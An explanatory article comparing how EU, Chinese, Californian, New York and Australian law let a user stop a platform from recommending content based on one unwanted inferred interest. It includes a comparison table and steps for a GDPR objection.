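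In case C-446/21, the Court of Justice limited the use of personal data for advertising. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had challenged how Facebook used data about him, including data from other websites and apps. He had received advertisements aimed at gay people although he had not mentioned his sexual orientation on his profile.

The Court ruled on 4 October 2024 that Meta could not target advertising by combining and analysing all the personal data it held, without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It based the ruling on *data minimisation*, the GDPR principle that a company may process only the data its purpose requires. It also found that keeping users' data indefinitely for targeted advertising interfered disproportionately with their rights.

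Schrems had also spoken about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not permit Meta to personalise his advertisements using other data about his orientation obtained outside the platform.

The ruling sets no maximum period, so national courts must decide how long is too long. It concerns advertising, not the choice of videos or articles in a feed. Data minimisation applies to both, but a company can more plausibly claim that users want a personalised feed than personalised advertisements. The ruling is most useful to someone whose advertisements still reflect what they did ten years ago. It is less useful to the person who read about an illness for two weeks, because that reading was recent when the problem began.

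### Deleting tags in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closest to covering a single inferred interest. Article 17 requires a service to let users choose or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that it uses for recommendations. The service must also offer either an option that doesn't target those characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the service must immediately stop providing them.

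A tag is a profile entry such as "fishing" or "new parent". A man who once bought a fishing rod as a present could delete "fishing" and keep the rest of his profile. Neither article of the DSA gives him the right to do this.

The article doesn't expressly require that a deleted tag stay deleted. If the man later watches one fishing video, the service could claim that it has inferred the tag again. The rule also fits older systems better than newer ones. A ranker that works directly from the man's past actions can favour fishing without a stored tag, so deleting the tag might change little.

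### State laws on minors' feeds in the United States

New York and California have restricted personalised feeds for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, prohibits platforms from providing an "addictive feed" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. The term broadly covers feeds that select or rank posts using information associated with the user or their device. Exceptions include posts the user has expressly asked for. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules for it.

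California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged it as a violation of free speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it while the case continued.

These laws distinguish between explicit and implicit feedback. A 15-year-old can still receive what she deliberately asks for, but the platform can't build her feed from what she lingered on. However, if a parent consents, the platform can use her whole profile again, and neither law gives her a way to remove a single interest from it. Both laws stop protecting her when she turns 18.

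California's general privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences as personal information. Adults in the state can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information and to delete personal information it collected from them. But a company could argue that the right to delete doesn't cover an inference, because the company produced it and didn't collect it from anyone.

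### Australia's off switch

Platforms in Australia will have to let users turn off algorithms, according to So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026). The government published a draft on 8 September 2026, and parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November, after a deal between the governing Labor Party and the Greens. The duties do not apply for another year, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

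Under the Australian government's "My Feed, My Way" plan (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. People over 16 will be able to choose between recommended content and posts from the accounts they follow.

The government also wants the choice to last. UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, which summarises a BBC report from before the bill passed, describes requirements that the selected feed not change without the user's explicit consent, even after they leave the app, and that the feed of followed accounts not be less convenient or have fewer functions. The consent requirement resembles the Dutch order, and the one about functions covers the complaint that the Dutch appeal judges did not consider.

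Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the minister could require particular services to provide particular "user empowerment tools". The draft's example was a tool that gives users control over the kind of content a service recommends. The draft did not itself require platforms to let people remove a single interest, but the minister could use this power to require it.

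Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater (Goel, 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*). People can also sue a platform over breaches that cause them loss or damage. This probably won't help someone whose only complaint is a year of unwanted wedding videos, because they would struggle to show a loss.

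The most relevant criticism comes from three Australian researchers who support the wider duty of care. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, argue that a platform can't switch its algorithms off, because it needs them to detect spam, remove harmful posts and find things among more material than anyone could look through. A chronological feed also follows rules about what to include and in what order, so a choice between two feeds the platform designed gives people only limited control. The researchers suggest letting people name the sources they value most, or giving them more control over what the ranking aims for.

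Their objection is strong for anyone with a stale preference, because the off switch would remove the illness from the reader's feed along with all the recommendations she likes. UA.News mentions a survey in which about two-thirds of Generation Z respondents said they would keep algorithmic recommendations, although almost half of all Australians were willing to turn them off. For those willing to do so, a switch that stays off has the advantage of being easy to understand and easy for a regulator to check.

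Opposition politicians and the US ambassador have mainly raised a different concern. They warn that vague definitions of harm and large fines could lead platforms to remove lawful posts, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*. Their objection is to the duty to prevent harm, and a law could let users choose between feeds without imposing that duty.

### One interest, removed for good

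Suppose the illness reader is 34 and uses a very large social media platform. She wants it to permanently stop recommending material about the illness, without losing her other recommendations or the accounts she follows.

| Where she lives | Closest legal right | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Object to profiling on this interest and ask for its erasure | An express ban on inferring it again |
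| China | Delete the tag | An express ban on inferring it again, and profiles without tags |
| California | Ask the company to correct the inference | A clear right to have the inference deleted |
| New York | None in the law on feeds, which covers only minors | Any control for adults |
| Australia | From late 2027, choose a feed of followed accounts | Removal of one interest, unless a later rule requires it |

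In the EU she could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the company for a copy of her data, including inferred interests, and find out which legal ground it relies on for personalising her feed. It normally has one month to answer.
2. Object to any further profiling based on an interest in the illness. She should explain that her friend is well and that the articles distress her, because outside marketing an objection must rest on the person's particular situation.
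3. Ask the company to erase the inferred interest and the two weeks of records behind it.
4. Object separately to advertising based on the interest, which the company must stop without weighing its own interests against hers.
5. If the company refuses, complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

The objection is the most important of these steps because erasure deals with data the company already holds, while an objection also concerns what the company does next. Article 21 doesn't require her to object to all profiling at once.

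The company might answer that it personalises the feed to fulfil its contract with her, in which case she would have no right to object. The Court of Justice weakened that argument in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), where it doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it, but a consent form usually covers personalisation as a whole, so she might lose all her recommendations to get rid of one topic.

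Because the topic is an illness, she has an extra argument that a man tired of fishing tackle lacks. The GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In October 2024, in a case about online pharmacies, the Court treated orders for medicines as health data even when the customer might have been buying for someone else. An inferred interest in a disease might also count as data about the reader's health, although the company could reply that reading an article reveals much less than ordering a medicine.

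Suppose the company grants all her requests. Three months later she opens one article about the illness because a colleague has it. That click creates a new record, and the GDPR does not specify whether her earlier objection covers a new inference from it. Her best argument is that she objected to a kind of profiling and not to a particular set of clicks. The company also has to keep a note of her objection in order to respect it, so some record linking her to the illness will remain. If the company trained a ranking model on her clicks before deleting them, the model may still reflect them.

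None of the five places has an explicit rule that a deliberate rejection takes priority over later behaviour. When a person rejects an inferred interest, such a rule could bar the platform from recommending anything because of that interest, or inferring it again, until the person withdraws the rejection. It would need exceptions for searches, followed accounts and emergency warnings.

Filters miss some items, so a platform could not comply perfectly. A regulator could instead require the platform to keep the topic's share of her feed close to its share of a new user's feed, and check this with copied accounts. That would also cover systems that store no tags, because the regulator would measure what the platform recommends rather than what its profile of her contains.
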